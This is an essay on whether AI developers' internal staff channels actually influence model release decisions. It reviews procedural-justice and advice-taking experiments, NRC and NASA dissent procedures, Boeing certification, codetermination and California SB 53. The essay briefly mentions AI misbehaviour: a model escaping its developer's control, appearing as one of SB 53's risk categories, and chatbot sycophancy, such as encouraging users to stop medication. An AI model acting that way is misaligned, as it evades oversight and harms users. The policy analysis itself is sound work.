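Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the goal. Others could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, and the rest could not comment. The students then rated how fair the procedure was.

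Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could not influence the goal, but they still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. People also seem to value being asked because it suggests that the person in charge respects them.

Staff satisfaction with an internal channel is therefore weak evidence of influence. If a developer sets up a feedback group and its members then rate the release process as fairer, their ratings might have risen even if the group had met after the launch decision. Lind and colleagues' results suggest that ratings would rise more if the group met beforehand, but a company that surveys only its own staff has no comparison group and can't tell a large rise from a small one. Even if all 16 people in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey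 had called the process fair, that would have shown little about whether their answers could delay the release.

Later research supports the general finding. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice* (2000) treats it as established that having a say makes a procedure seem fairer, both because people hope to change the outcome and for reasons unrelated to it. A meta-analysis of 27 workplace studies of performance appraisals (Cawley, Keeping and Levy, 1998) found that most of employees' reactions, including satisfaction, were more closely related to having a chance to express themselves than to influencing the result. An appraisal differs from a product launch, but these were real employees discussing something that mattered to them.

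Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks about a decision or the institution that made it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that the fairness of the outcome matters more for people's satisfaction with a decision, while the fairness of the procedure matters more for their opinion of the institution. An employee might therefore be unhappy about a launch and still approve of how the company makes release decisions. Their main conclusion is that people react less negatively to a bad outcome when they think the procedure was fair. A well-run consultation could therefore reduce complaints from employees whom management overruled.

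### When asking for views causes resentment

Giving people a say can leave them less satisfied with a decision. In experiments published in 1979, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues studied participants who received an unfair result from a decision-maker. Participants who had a say were generally more satisfied with the result. But if they learned that their peers also thought it unfair, this advantage disappeared, and those who had spoken could end up less satisfied than those who hadn't. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

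The effect depends on a disappointing outcome and some reason to distrust it, such as the agreement of colleagues. Both conditions were met at Google in 2023, when the company launched Bard after employees had asked it not to, and those employees could see on an internal message group that many others agreed with them. They might well have been less angry if nobody had asked them to test Bard.

De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied "pseudo voice", in which a manager asks for employees' views without intending to consider them. They surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation and did not control what any manager did. The employees reported how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Fourteen managers answered some of the same questions.

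Employees with more opportunity to give their opinions spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their views (interaction coefficient −0.21). Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict. De Vries and colleagues concluded that people who recognise pseudo voice "stop talking and start fighting".

That conclusion goes further than the data support. On a scale from 1 to 7, employees rated their managers' disregard at only 2.08 on average, so few can have felt badly ignored. Even among employees whose rating was one standard deviation above the average, the published coefficients imply a small positive link between opportunity and speaking up. The survey is better evidence that asking helps less when managers ignore the answers than that asking does harm. It also measured everything at about the same time, and people in a quarrelsome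 team may speak up less because of the quarrels.

The managers rated disregard at 2.50, slightly higher than the employees did. This is weak evidence because there were only 14 managers, but it suggests that employees can overestimate how much attention their input receives. They may also underestimate it. If executives narrow a release because of a tester's report but never tell the tester, the tester may reasonably assume that nobody read the report.

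These findings can be reconciled with those of Lind and colleagues. The students who spoke late knew that the experimenter had already set the goal, so they had little reason to feel deceived. Staff may likewise be grateful rather than resentful if a developer tells them that the launch is settled and then asks what they think. A lack of anger is therefore no better evidence of influence than satisfaction is.

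Repetition probably changes this, because Lind and colleagues' students went through the procedure only once, while employees of an AI company may test several models a year and can compare what they said with what happened. De Vries and colleagues expected pseudo voice to work for a single decision and then fail as employees realized their input was being ignored. Their survey did not follow anyone over time, so it could not test this prediction, which remains plausible.

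### How far advice moves an opinion

Experiments on advice usually ask a participant to estimate a number, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The participant then sees another person's estimate and can revise the first answer. Researchers calculate the weight the participant gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A participant who first answers $10, sees an adviser's estimate of $20 and settles on $13 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. If the participant and the adviser are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 usually gives the most accurate answers, because their errors partly cancel out.

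Most people give advice less weight than that. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. A meta-analysis of 129 datasets by Bailey and colleagues (2022) found an average weight of just under 0.4, which means that people do move towards the advice, but usually less than halfway.

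Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers gain and lose reputations quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. This is a problem for testers who look for rare flaws, because most of their warnings are false alarms and each false alarm may reduce people's trust in them.

Adding more advisers may help less than staff expect. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight. If executives behave the same way, eight employees with the same objection would move them little more than two would. But the experiments used numerical estimates from people with no power over the participant, whereas eight researchers who might resign together give an executive another reason to listen.

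### Advice to people with power

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging suggestions, which aim to change an accepted practice, from supportive ones, which aim to preserve it. Using workplace data and experiments, Burris found that managers were less likely to endorse challenging suggestions. Managers also rated employees who made such suggestions as worse performers, apparently because they saw those employees as more threatening and less loyal.

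A request to cancel a launch challenges executives' plans about as strongly as a suggestion can. Staff might do better to present a delay as a way to protect a product that everyone wants to succeed. Some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed took a similar approach by avoiding the word "ethics". But executives may then hear a milder warning than staff meant to give.

Power can also make people rely less on advice that doesn't challenge them. In two experiments reported in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison and colleagues, some participants wrote about a time when they had power and others about a time when they lacked it. Those who recalled having power were then more confident in their own estimates and gave advice less weight, although their initial estimates were no more accurate. Power seems to reduce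 advice taking partly by making people more confident in their own judgment.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used a similar writing exercise and found a much larger effect.

| Experiment | Participants | What they estimated | Weight on advice after recalling power | Weight after recalling a lack of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, Study 3 | 254 adults, including a neutral group | Coins in jars | 0.19 | 0.28 |
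| See and colleagues, Study 4 | 126 undergraduates | University tuition fees | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Tost and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 132 students | Coins in jars | 0.14 | 0.63 |

In See and colleagues' Study 3, power explained about 5% of the variation in advice-taking that the other measures did not explain. The equivalent figure in Tost and colleagues' Experiment 2 was 35%. Nearly all of the difference comes from participants who recalled a lack of power. The two studies found quite similar results for participants who felt powerful, who are the better comparison for executives.

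Tost and colleagues also tested whether powerful people make an exception for experts. In their third experiment, participants who had recalled a lack of power completely ignored an expert's advice in 6.7% of their judgements, compared with 31.0% for an average adviser. Those who had recalled having power ignored the expert 56.0% of the time and the average adviser 53.3% of the time, and they felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert. In a fourth experiment, the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their adviser, and those participants gave more weight to experts than to novices. If this applies to companies, an executive may take a safety team's advice more readily when the team has worked with them throughout development than when it appears as an opponent in the last week.

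These larger effects call for caution because one of the three researchers, Francesca Gino, co-authored four papers in which *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) reported evidence of fraud. Journals have since retracted all four, according to Data Colada, the blog that published the evidence. Gino denies wrongdoing, and the 2012 paper on power was not among the four. As far as the bloggers knew, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data in the papers the blog examined. Many Co-Authors, a project that asks Gino's collaborators who collected the data for their joint studies, publishes their answers without vetting them. None of this is evidence against the experiments on power, but the smaller effects that See and colleagues found without Gino are a safer guide.

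See and colleagues also tested the idea outside the laboratory. They asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time work, how much power they had in their jobs. Coworkers then rated how open each person was to advice. The correlation between power and openness was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. The link was clearer after controlling for gender, how long the person and the coworkers had worked together, and whether the coworkers thought the person was a good leader, but the standardised effect was still only −0.12. Power may make real managers less open to advice, but on this evidence it is far from the main difference between good listeners and bad ones.

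The effect on accuracy is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. In Study 4, participants who had recalled having power misjudged tuition fees by an average of $10,015 in their final estimates, compared with $8,748 for the others. If power had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

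For a release, people's ordinary tendency to discount advice may matter more than the extra discounting that comes with power. In the earlier example, where one company would accept at most a 10% chance of a serious flaw, a tester's flag should raise an executive's estimate from 5% to about 17%. An executive who gave the flag a weight of 0.19 would move to only about 7%, and one who gave it a weight of 0.28 would move to between 8 and 9%, so both would launch. An executive who moved halfway would reach 11% and stop the release. Making executives feel less powerful would not change the decision in this case, but persuading them to treat the testers' judgement as equal to their own would.

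### From coin jars to a launch

Executives differ from these participants in ways that could make them listen more or less. Most participants in the experiments on power were students, who were made to feel powerful by writing for a few minutes about a memory of having power. An executive may have had power for years, and may have employees who know how to win her over. She also has a board, lawyers and a reputation to consider, and she can ask the testers questions, while participants who saw a stranger's number on a screen couldn't ask about it.

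The stakes in the experiments were very low. Tost and colleagues paid participants a dollar for each sufficiently accurate estimate in their first two experiments. See and colleagues offered some participants in Study 4 the chance to win a $50 gift card, and this made no difference to the results. The same may not be true of the stakes in a billion-dollar decision. Greater stakes might lead executives to study a warning more carefully, or make it harder for them to accept that a product they have promised to customers has a serious fault.

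In most of these experiments the adviser also had no information that the participant lacked. Reviewers of a release usually know more than the executive, so their advice should be more persuasive, as Aghion and Tirole would expect, but an executive who moves halfway towards it may not be moving far enough. *Context of advice*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, makes the same point about experiments with expert advisers, where giving both opinions equal weight undervalues the expert's. Another chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends discounting advice as a reasonable habit, because trusting people too readily can be harmful.

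Perhaps the greatest difference is that the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. They could revise an estimate of some coins without disappointing anyone, yet most moved less than halfway toward the advice. An executive who accepts a warning may have to give up weeks of revenue, break a public promise and let a competitor launch first. The experiments measure only how far advice changes people's beliefs, so they leave out what people give up by acting on it.

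A developer could quite easily measure how much its executives discount advice. Each executive would estimate the probability that the model has a serious flaw, both before and after reading the reviewers' report. If the reviewers also gave a probability, the company could calculate how much weight each executive gave their advice for every launch, and could see whether the executives ignored the reviewers or believed them and launched anyway.

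## Evidence from other industries: dissent procedures and worker representation

An executive at an AI developer can leave a tester's warning unanswered, but managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, must normally respond once an employee files a formal objection. NASA adopted a similar procedure after it lost two space shuttles. The law goes further in American aircraft manufacturing, where some employees can approve designs, and in many German companies, where some can sit on a board.

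### Objecting to a draft at the nuclear regulator

Before the NRC issues an official document, such as an inspection report, the employees who worked on it record whether they agree with it. Someone who disagrees can file a non-concurrence. NRC (2020) sets out the procedure in a handbook:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with managers. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with the reasons for objecting and a proposed alternative.
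2. The employee's supervisor reads the form and can add comments.
3. A senior manager, normally one above the person who will sign the document, appoints a coordinator. The coordinator and the employee agree on a summary of the issues.
4. If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator writes one. Everyone whose agreement the document needs then sees the file, and people who had already agreed can change their minds.
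5. The senior manager makes the final decision, and only then does the signer sign the document.

The last step gives the employee a power that few AI workers have. The objection normally holds up the decision until management has dealt with it. In rare circumstances the signer can go ahead earlier after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme. Employees should not have to answer for the delay their objection causes. Management can end the hold by explaining why it disagrees, so an employee can delay a document but not stop it.

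Only people who wrote, contributed to or had to review the document have a right to use the procedure. Others can ask management for permission. In an AI company, a similar rule would protect assigned reviewers but not an engineer on another product.

### Objecting after the decision

Contractors and almost all employees can file a differing professional opinion on a position the agency has already adopted, whether or not they worked on the matter. The form asks which position they dispute, what might happen if the agency keeps it, and whom they would like on the panel that reviews the case. NRC (2023) gives a target for each stage.

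| Stage | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| The programme manager screens the objection | 10 |
| The programme manager tries to settle it informally | 10 |
| Managers set up a panel in consultation with the employee | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| A senior manager decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The panel normally has three members, including one from the employee's list. None should have authority over the employee and, where possible, none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel may interview people, examine records and seek outside expertise. It must ignore the employee's possible motives.

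The panel's conclusions do not bind the manager who decides, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. That manager must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to understand it. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff manager, or in some cases to the commissioners themselves. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to decide appeals within 77 business days, and there is no further appeal.

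Employees can ask the NRC to publish the case file, but management makes the final decision. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and posts closed cases on an internal website. Staff must also tell the commissioners about significant disagreements behind a recommendation. In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff disclosed that they had considered a non-concurrence on one of the proposals. At Google in 2023, by contrast, the leaders who approved Bard may never have seen the reviewers' finding that it was not ready.

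When staff object after a decision, the decision takes effect while they wait for an answer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a commentary by an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, describes a reactor with a badly damaged emergency diesel generator. Its licence allowed it to run for up to 10 days with the generator in that condition. The owner asked for 21 days and later for 62, the NRC approved the requests, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval. Under the 2023 target of 135 business days, about six months, an answer would come long after a 62-day extension had expired. The employees could still have changed how the agency handled the next such request.

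### How often staff object and whether it changes anything

NRC employees seldom use either procedure. They filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, and managers had decided 24 of them, according to NRC (2014). NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* contains yearly figures for both procedures.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (probably incomplete) |
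|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing professional opinions | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Non-concurrences | 12 | 13 | 22 | 16 | 4 |

The NRC's Differing Views Program had about 20 cases a year from 2014 to 2017, at an agency that makes thousands of decisions annually. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the number had fallen to about 10 a year or fewer by 2026. The fall could mean that managers now settle more disagreements early, or that fewer employees think it worth objecting.

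None of these figures shows how many objections changed a decision. The NRC could work out part of the answer, because the cover sheet of every non-concurrence records whether the employee came to agree, agreed with some of the changes but still objected, or continued to object, and whether the agency withdrew the document. A published yearly count of these outcomes would be better evidence of influence than anything AI developers have released, although an employee might agree because the coordinator's explanation was convincing rather than because the document changed.

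The agency's managers seem to see the main purpose of the procedures as giving staff a formal way to speak and get a response. For *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and interviewed managers and staff. Those interviewed largely agreed that the agency values this purpose enough to keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision. Lind and colleagues similarly found that people value a chance to speak even when it is too late to affect the decision. Harrison also compared the NRC with NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and air traffic control at the Federal Aviation Administration. None of those three measured how well its dissent procedure worked except through staff surveys.

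### Trust and retaliation

In a staff survey the NRC cited in 2014, only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. People who had filed objections were much less positive. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that in a 2013 survey of staff who had used the non-concurrence process, only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. About three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought managers had passed them over for promotion.

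These percentages describe very few people. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) estimated from the reported percentages that a related survey of employees who had filed differing professional opinions had only nine respondents in 2013 and possibly just one in 2016. People who file a formal objection have also already failed to persuade their managers informally, so they are likely to be less satisfied than other staff, though their colleagues still hear what happened to them.

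Surveys of the whole workforce avoid the problem of small numbers. In 2015, 68% of NRC employees agreed that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction within the previous year. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called these results unacceptable and pointed out that the NRC had intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers was afraid to speak. The agency's own study found that there may have been about five reports of reprisal in three years, far fewer than the surveys might suggest. Fear of retaliation can be common even where proven retaliation is rare, and it still discourages objections.

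The problem has also lasted a long time. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2000 audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, traced weaknesses and fear of reprisal back through earlier reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994. In 2019 NRC staff were still preparing options for how employees could report retaliation for raising safety concerns, and the agency had a policy on such reports by 2023. An AI developer that introduces a dissent procedure should probably expect to spend years convincing its staff that it is safe to use.

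### The faster procedure of 2026

Non-concurrences had typically taken 59 business days, and differing professional opinions often missed their 135-day goal. In March 2026 the NRC cut its targets to 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. Congress and the president had pressed the agency to work more efficiently, and Congress had told it that a disagreement should affect schedules only in proportion to its importance for safety.

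To save time, the NRC now ranks objections by their importance for safety and spends more effort on the serious ones. It also checks whether it has already answered the same point, and frees the people handling a case from other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the change would not make reviews less thorough.

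Two trials are too few to confirm that. The old target gave a panel 75 business days to investigate, and the whole case must now finish within 21. The ranking also requires somebody to judge how serious an objection is before anyone has investigated it fully, which is difficult if the employee has found a new kind of fault. But speed helps the person who objects, because managers are more likely to tolerate a two-week hold than a three-month one, and a quick answer can arrive while the decision is still easy to change.

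### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. The forecast was far below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature on the coldest earlier launch, after which they had found a serious gas leak past a seal.

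NASA managers on the conference call attacked the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until a senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch. A booster joint failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

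Thiokol's engineers had more than most internal channels provide. The company's leaders and the customer were on the call, the engineers had hours to make their case, and their first recommendation was clear. NASA would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol effectively had a veto. But the company's managers controlled that veto and could overrule the engineers in half an hour.

The engineers' evidence looked weaker than it was. They could not say at exactly what temperature the seals would fail, and they had also found damage after a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, also looked at the undamaged ones. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had shown damage, compared with three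 of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%

That calculation benefits a little from hindsight, since it uses a dividing line that fits the data, but the figures existed before the launch. With another day to prepare, someone might have turned a contested opinion into a table that managers would have found hard to dismiss.

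The burden of proof also changed that evening. NASA normally expected contractors to show that a launch was safe, but Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that he had felt Thiokol needed to prove it was unsafe. The executives in the earlier example stop a launch only if a flaw is likely enough, and this change amounts to raising that threshold after seeing the warning. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never learned that Thiokol had first recommended against launching.

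### NASA's dissent rule and technical authority

After the accident NASA set up a safety office outside the shuttle programme, but this did not solve the problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and its seven crew members died. The investigation board recommended a technical authority independent of the programme's budget and schedule.

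NASA now separates project management from technical authority. Project managers are responsible for cost, schedule and results. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health have separate management and funding, and a project manager needs their agreement to depart from the technical requirements they oversee. They are also assigned to review a mission's readiness, and their own managers do not depend on the launch date.

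Any member of a NASA team can use the dissent rule. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it anyway, or ask for a formal review by higher management. In a formal dissent, both sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on and their competing positions, and take it to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's Administrator. Writing the document together makes it harder for a manager to report a risk to superiors but leave out the recommendation that came with it.

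Evidence about how the system works comes mainly from individual launches. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two objectors did not appeal, partly for the same reason, and Discovery returned safely. Griffin had known about their objections and answered them. Before the 1986 Challenger launch, the most senior officials could not do this because they did not know that engineers had objected.

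Three years later a review did hold up a launch. A valve had broken on an earlier shuttle flight, and in February 2009 the engineering and safety organisations were not satisfied that the next flight could tolerate another failure. Managers postponed the launch while engineers ran more tests, and Discovery flew in March, about a month later than planned. This is a plausible case of influence, although managers might have waited anyway because a part had already broken. The reviewers asked only for a delay to answer a specific question.

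The two cases provide little evidence of how often dissent succeeds. NASA gave Harrison's review no information that could settle the question, because the agency assessed its dissent procedure only through survey questions.

### Certification engineers at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every aircraft design itself, so it authorizes certain employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to decide on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet safety rules. On paper, these employees have much more power than an AI company's review panel, because Boeing cannot sell an aircraft without their approval or the FAA's.

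Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested this arrangement, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. They killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS would be vulnerable if a single sensor failed, but Boeing approved a design that relied on one sensor at a time.

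A US House of Representatives committee published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was certifying the aircraft. The authorised employees had formal powers under federal law, but 39% of those who responded had still perceived undue pressure from Boeing, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not establish that this pressure produced the faulty design.

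Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA a larger role in approving the individuals who act on its behalf, assigned FAA advisers to them, and allowed penalties against supervisors who interfere with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit to give ordinary product managers less control over it. In 2024, an expert panel set up by the law found that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still affect the engineers' pay and layoff ranking.

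That finding is especially relevant to AI developers. Congress tried to protect Boeing employees with legal authority and a direct line to the regulator, but four years after the law passed they still depended on Boeing for their salaries. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group each year, and those members have no government adviser to call.

### Workers on company boards

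Under a system called codetermination, German law gives employees seats on many companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee top managers. Employees usually hold a third of the seats in medium-sized companies. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they generally hold half, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a tie-breaking vote.

Comparing companies that have worker directors with companies that don't would be misleading, because they also differ in size, age and industry. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) avoided this problem by using a change in German law. Stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees were exempt from the one-third rule if they were incorporated after 10 August 1994, while older ones had to keep their worker directors. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before and after that date. To remove any general difference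 between older and younger firms, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the change did not affect.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. Critics of codetermination had expected owners to invest less once workers could claim more of the returns. The requirement to have worker directors did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profits. Worker directors therefore seem to have affected some decisions, though they did not win their colleagues a larger share of the income.

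Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a weaker right in Finland. Since 1991, Finnish companies with at least 150 employees have had to give workers representation on a board, a management group or an advisory council if the workers ask for it. The representatives are a small minority, and the law was mainly meant to improve communication. The researchers compared companies above the threshold with smaller ones, before and after the law, and found slightly higher productivity, more capital per worker and a somewhat better chance of survival among the companies it covered. Employees were no less likely to quit. Wages, job security and health improved slightly at most. When Finland extended shop-floor representation to smaller companies in 2008, the effects were similarly limited.

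If voice is an alternative to exit, as Hirschman argued, workers who gain a voice should quit less often. In Finland they did not, possibly because the new voice was too weak to matter to them or because they already had other ways to complain.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the research on codetermination and concluded that its effects on workers and companies are either zero or small and positive. They also compared countries before and after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s and found no effect on the wider economy or on the quality of industrial relations. They offer three explanations. The laws give workers little authority. Countries that pass such laws tend to have a lot of informal cooperation already, so a formal right adds little. Unions and collective bargaining may already settle many of the matters that a board representative could raise.

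The first explanation follows from the arithmetic of voting. Like the employees with minority seats in the earlier release committee example, three worker directors can't outvote six shareholder directors who vote together. Even on a board with equal numbers, the casting vote gives shareholders the win when each side votes together. Worker directors gain power when the shareholder directors split. If two of the six oppose a plan, the three worker directors can join them and defeat it by five votes to four. Their seats also give worker directors information and a regular chance to persuade, which may be how they encouraged investment.

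German works councils, which employees elect, have stronger rights over a narrower range of matters. An employer generally needs the council's agreement on working hours or on technology that monitors employees, and a conciliation committee can settle a deadlock. The council mostly has rights to be informed and consulted about what the company sells and when. It could therefore block software that monitors employees more easily than delay the release of a product that tracks the public.

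These studies measured wages, investment, productivity and jobs, but not whether worker representatives made products safer. A representative who persuaded a company to postpone one dangerous product in 20 years might save lives without changing average capital or wages. The research is therefore good evidence that minority seats seldom transform a company, but weak evidence about rare safety decisions.

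### Differences from an AI developer

| Setting | Where the staff's standing comes from | What they can do | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | A federal agency's rules | Hold up a draft and require an answer | Accidents, which are very rare |
| Thiokol in 1986 | The employer | Advise managers | An explosion seen on live television |
| NASA today | NASA's rules and a separate line of management | Require agreement on technical exceptions, or appeal | Loss of a spacecraft |
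| Boeing | The FAA, under federal law | Withhold approval of a design | Crashes and official investigations |
| German companies | National law | Vote as a minority or half of the board | Mostly gradual business results |
| Most internal channels at AI developers | The employer | Give an opinion | From public misbehaviour within days to harm that nobody traces |

The NRC's mandate is to protect the public, and unlike an AI developer, it loses no sales when an employee causes a delay. An AI developer's executives may also own shares in the company. If fear among staff and slow answers persisted for decades at the NRC, a company with a launch date may find it even harder to run the same procedure well. But a leading AI researcher may have more leverage than a reactor inspector, who has few comparable employers, because the researcher can threaten to join a competitor.

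AI developers also decide much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. Under the NRC's older timetable of 135 business days (27 weeks), a developer would often answer an objection to one model after releasing the next. The non-concurrence process suits a release better than the differing professional opinion does, because it applies before anyone signs, and the NRC's new target of about two or three weeks could fit into a launch schedule.

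A developer can withdraw a model after release unless it has released the weights, whereas NASA could not call back Challenger after launch. Being able to withdraw a model makes it more reasonable to release it despite an uncertain warning if the likely harm is small and easy to notice.

Engineers in the older industries can usually learn whether a warning was right. After the Challenger accident, for example, investigators recovered parts of the boosters and identified the joint that had failed. When a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication, the company may never hear about it, so a tester who objected to the launch may have no evidence that the objection was right. Reviewers at an AI developer may therefore find it harder to build a record of accurate warnings that would persuade executives to listen.

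## Rules that would oblige developers to answer their staff

At the NRC, a formal objection normally delays a document until a manager has dealt with the objection. No law gives employees of AI developers the same power over a release. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules that protect people who report serious dangers, and campaigners, researchers and trade unions have asked for more. The cases and experiments so far suggest five conditions that would make it harder for a developer to ignore its staff.

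### Five conditions

Staff need to give their views before management decides. A reviewer who sees a model three months before launch can ask for different training, while one who sees it in the last week can usually ask only for a delay or a disclaimer. California requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments as part of the decision to release a model. The assessment therefore has to come before the decision, but the company does not have to ask any employee for an opinion. The NRC's non-concurrence process goes further by giving staff a right to object before a decision is made.

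A duty to reply in writing would make somebody read a staff member's objection and give a reason that others can check. If OpenAI had required a manager to explain in writing why good scores outweighed the testers' unease about GPT-4o, someone might have noticed that none of the tests measured sycophancy. California requires monthly updates on certain reports. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to give feedback within about three months to people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Neither rule requires an answer before a launch.

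Blocking criteria fixed in advance reduce what staff have to prove. A tester only has to show that the model failed, not that the failure matters more than the profit from launching. Developers write these criteria in their own safety frameworks, but California requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish. A company that promises not to release a model with a certain fault can therefore break the law by releasing it. Promising only to use its judgement carries much less legal risk, so the law may encourage vague frameworks.

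Staff also need a way to reach people who are independent of the launch, as NASA's technical authorities are. In California, large AI developers must give employees' reports to their directors at least quarterly. Directors are more independent than a product manager, though they may own shares and also want the launch to go ahead.

Protection from retaliation makes people more willing to use the other four. Boeing's certification engineers had legal authority to withhold approval, but their managers could still affect their pay. State whistleblower laws meet this condition better than they meet the other four, but a company can protect an employee's job and still ignore the employee's warning.

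None of the five rules gives staff a vote. Even with all five in place, staff input would remain advisory, except where a blocking criterion applied that management could not waive.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. The company must give whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

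The process is for "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This resembles the distinction between assigned reviewers and other staff, but it is unclear who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a small team that deals with catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

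A covered employee can report two things through the process. One is a breach of SB 53's rules on transparency and safety frameworks. The other is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

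- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The limits exclude many of the warnings in the earlier cases. A chatbot that praises users for stopping medication might harm thousands of people, but not in a single incident. Erotic chats with minors would not fit any of the three categories.

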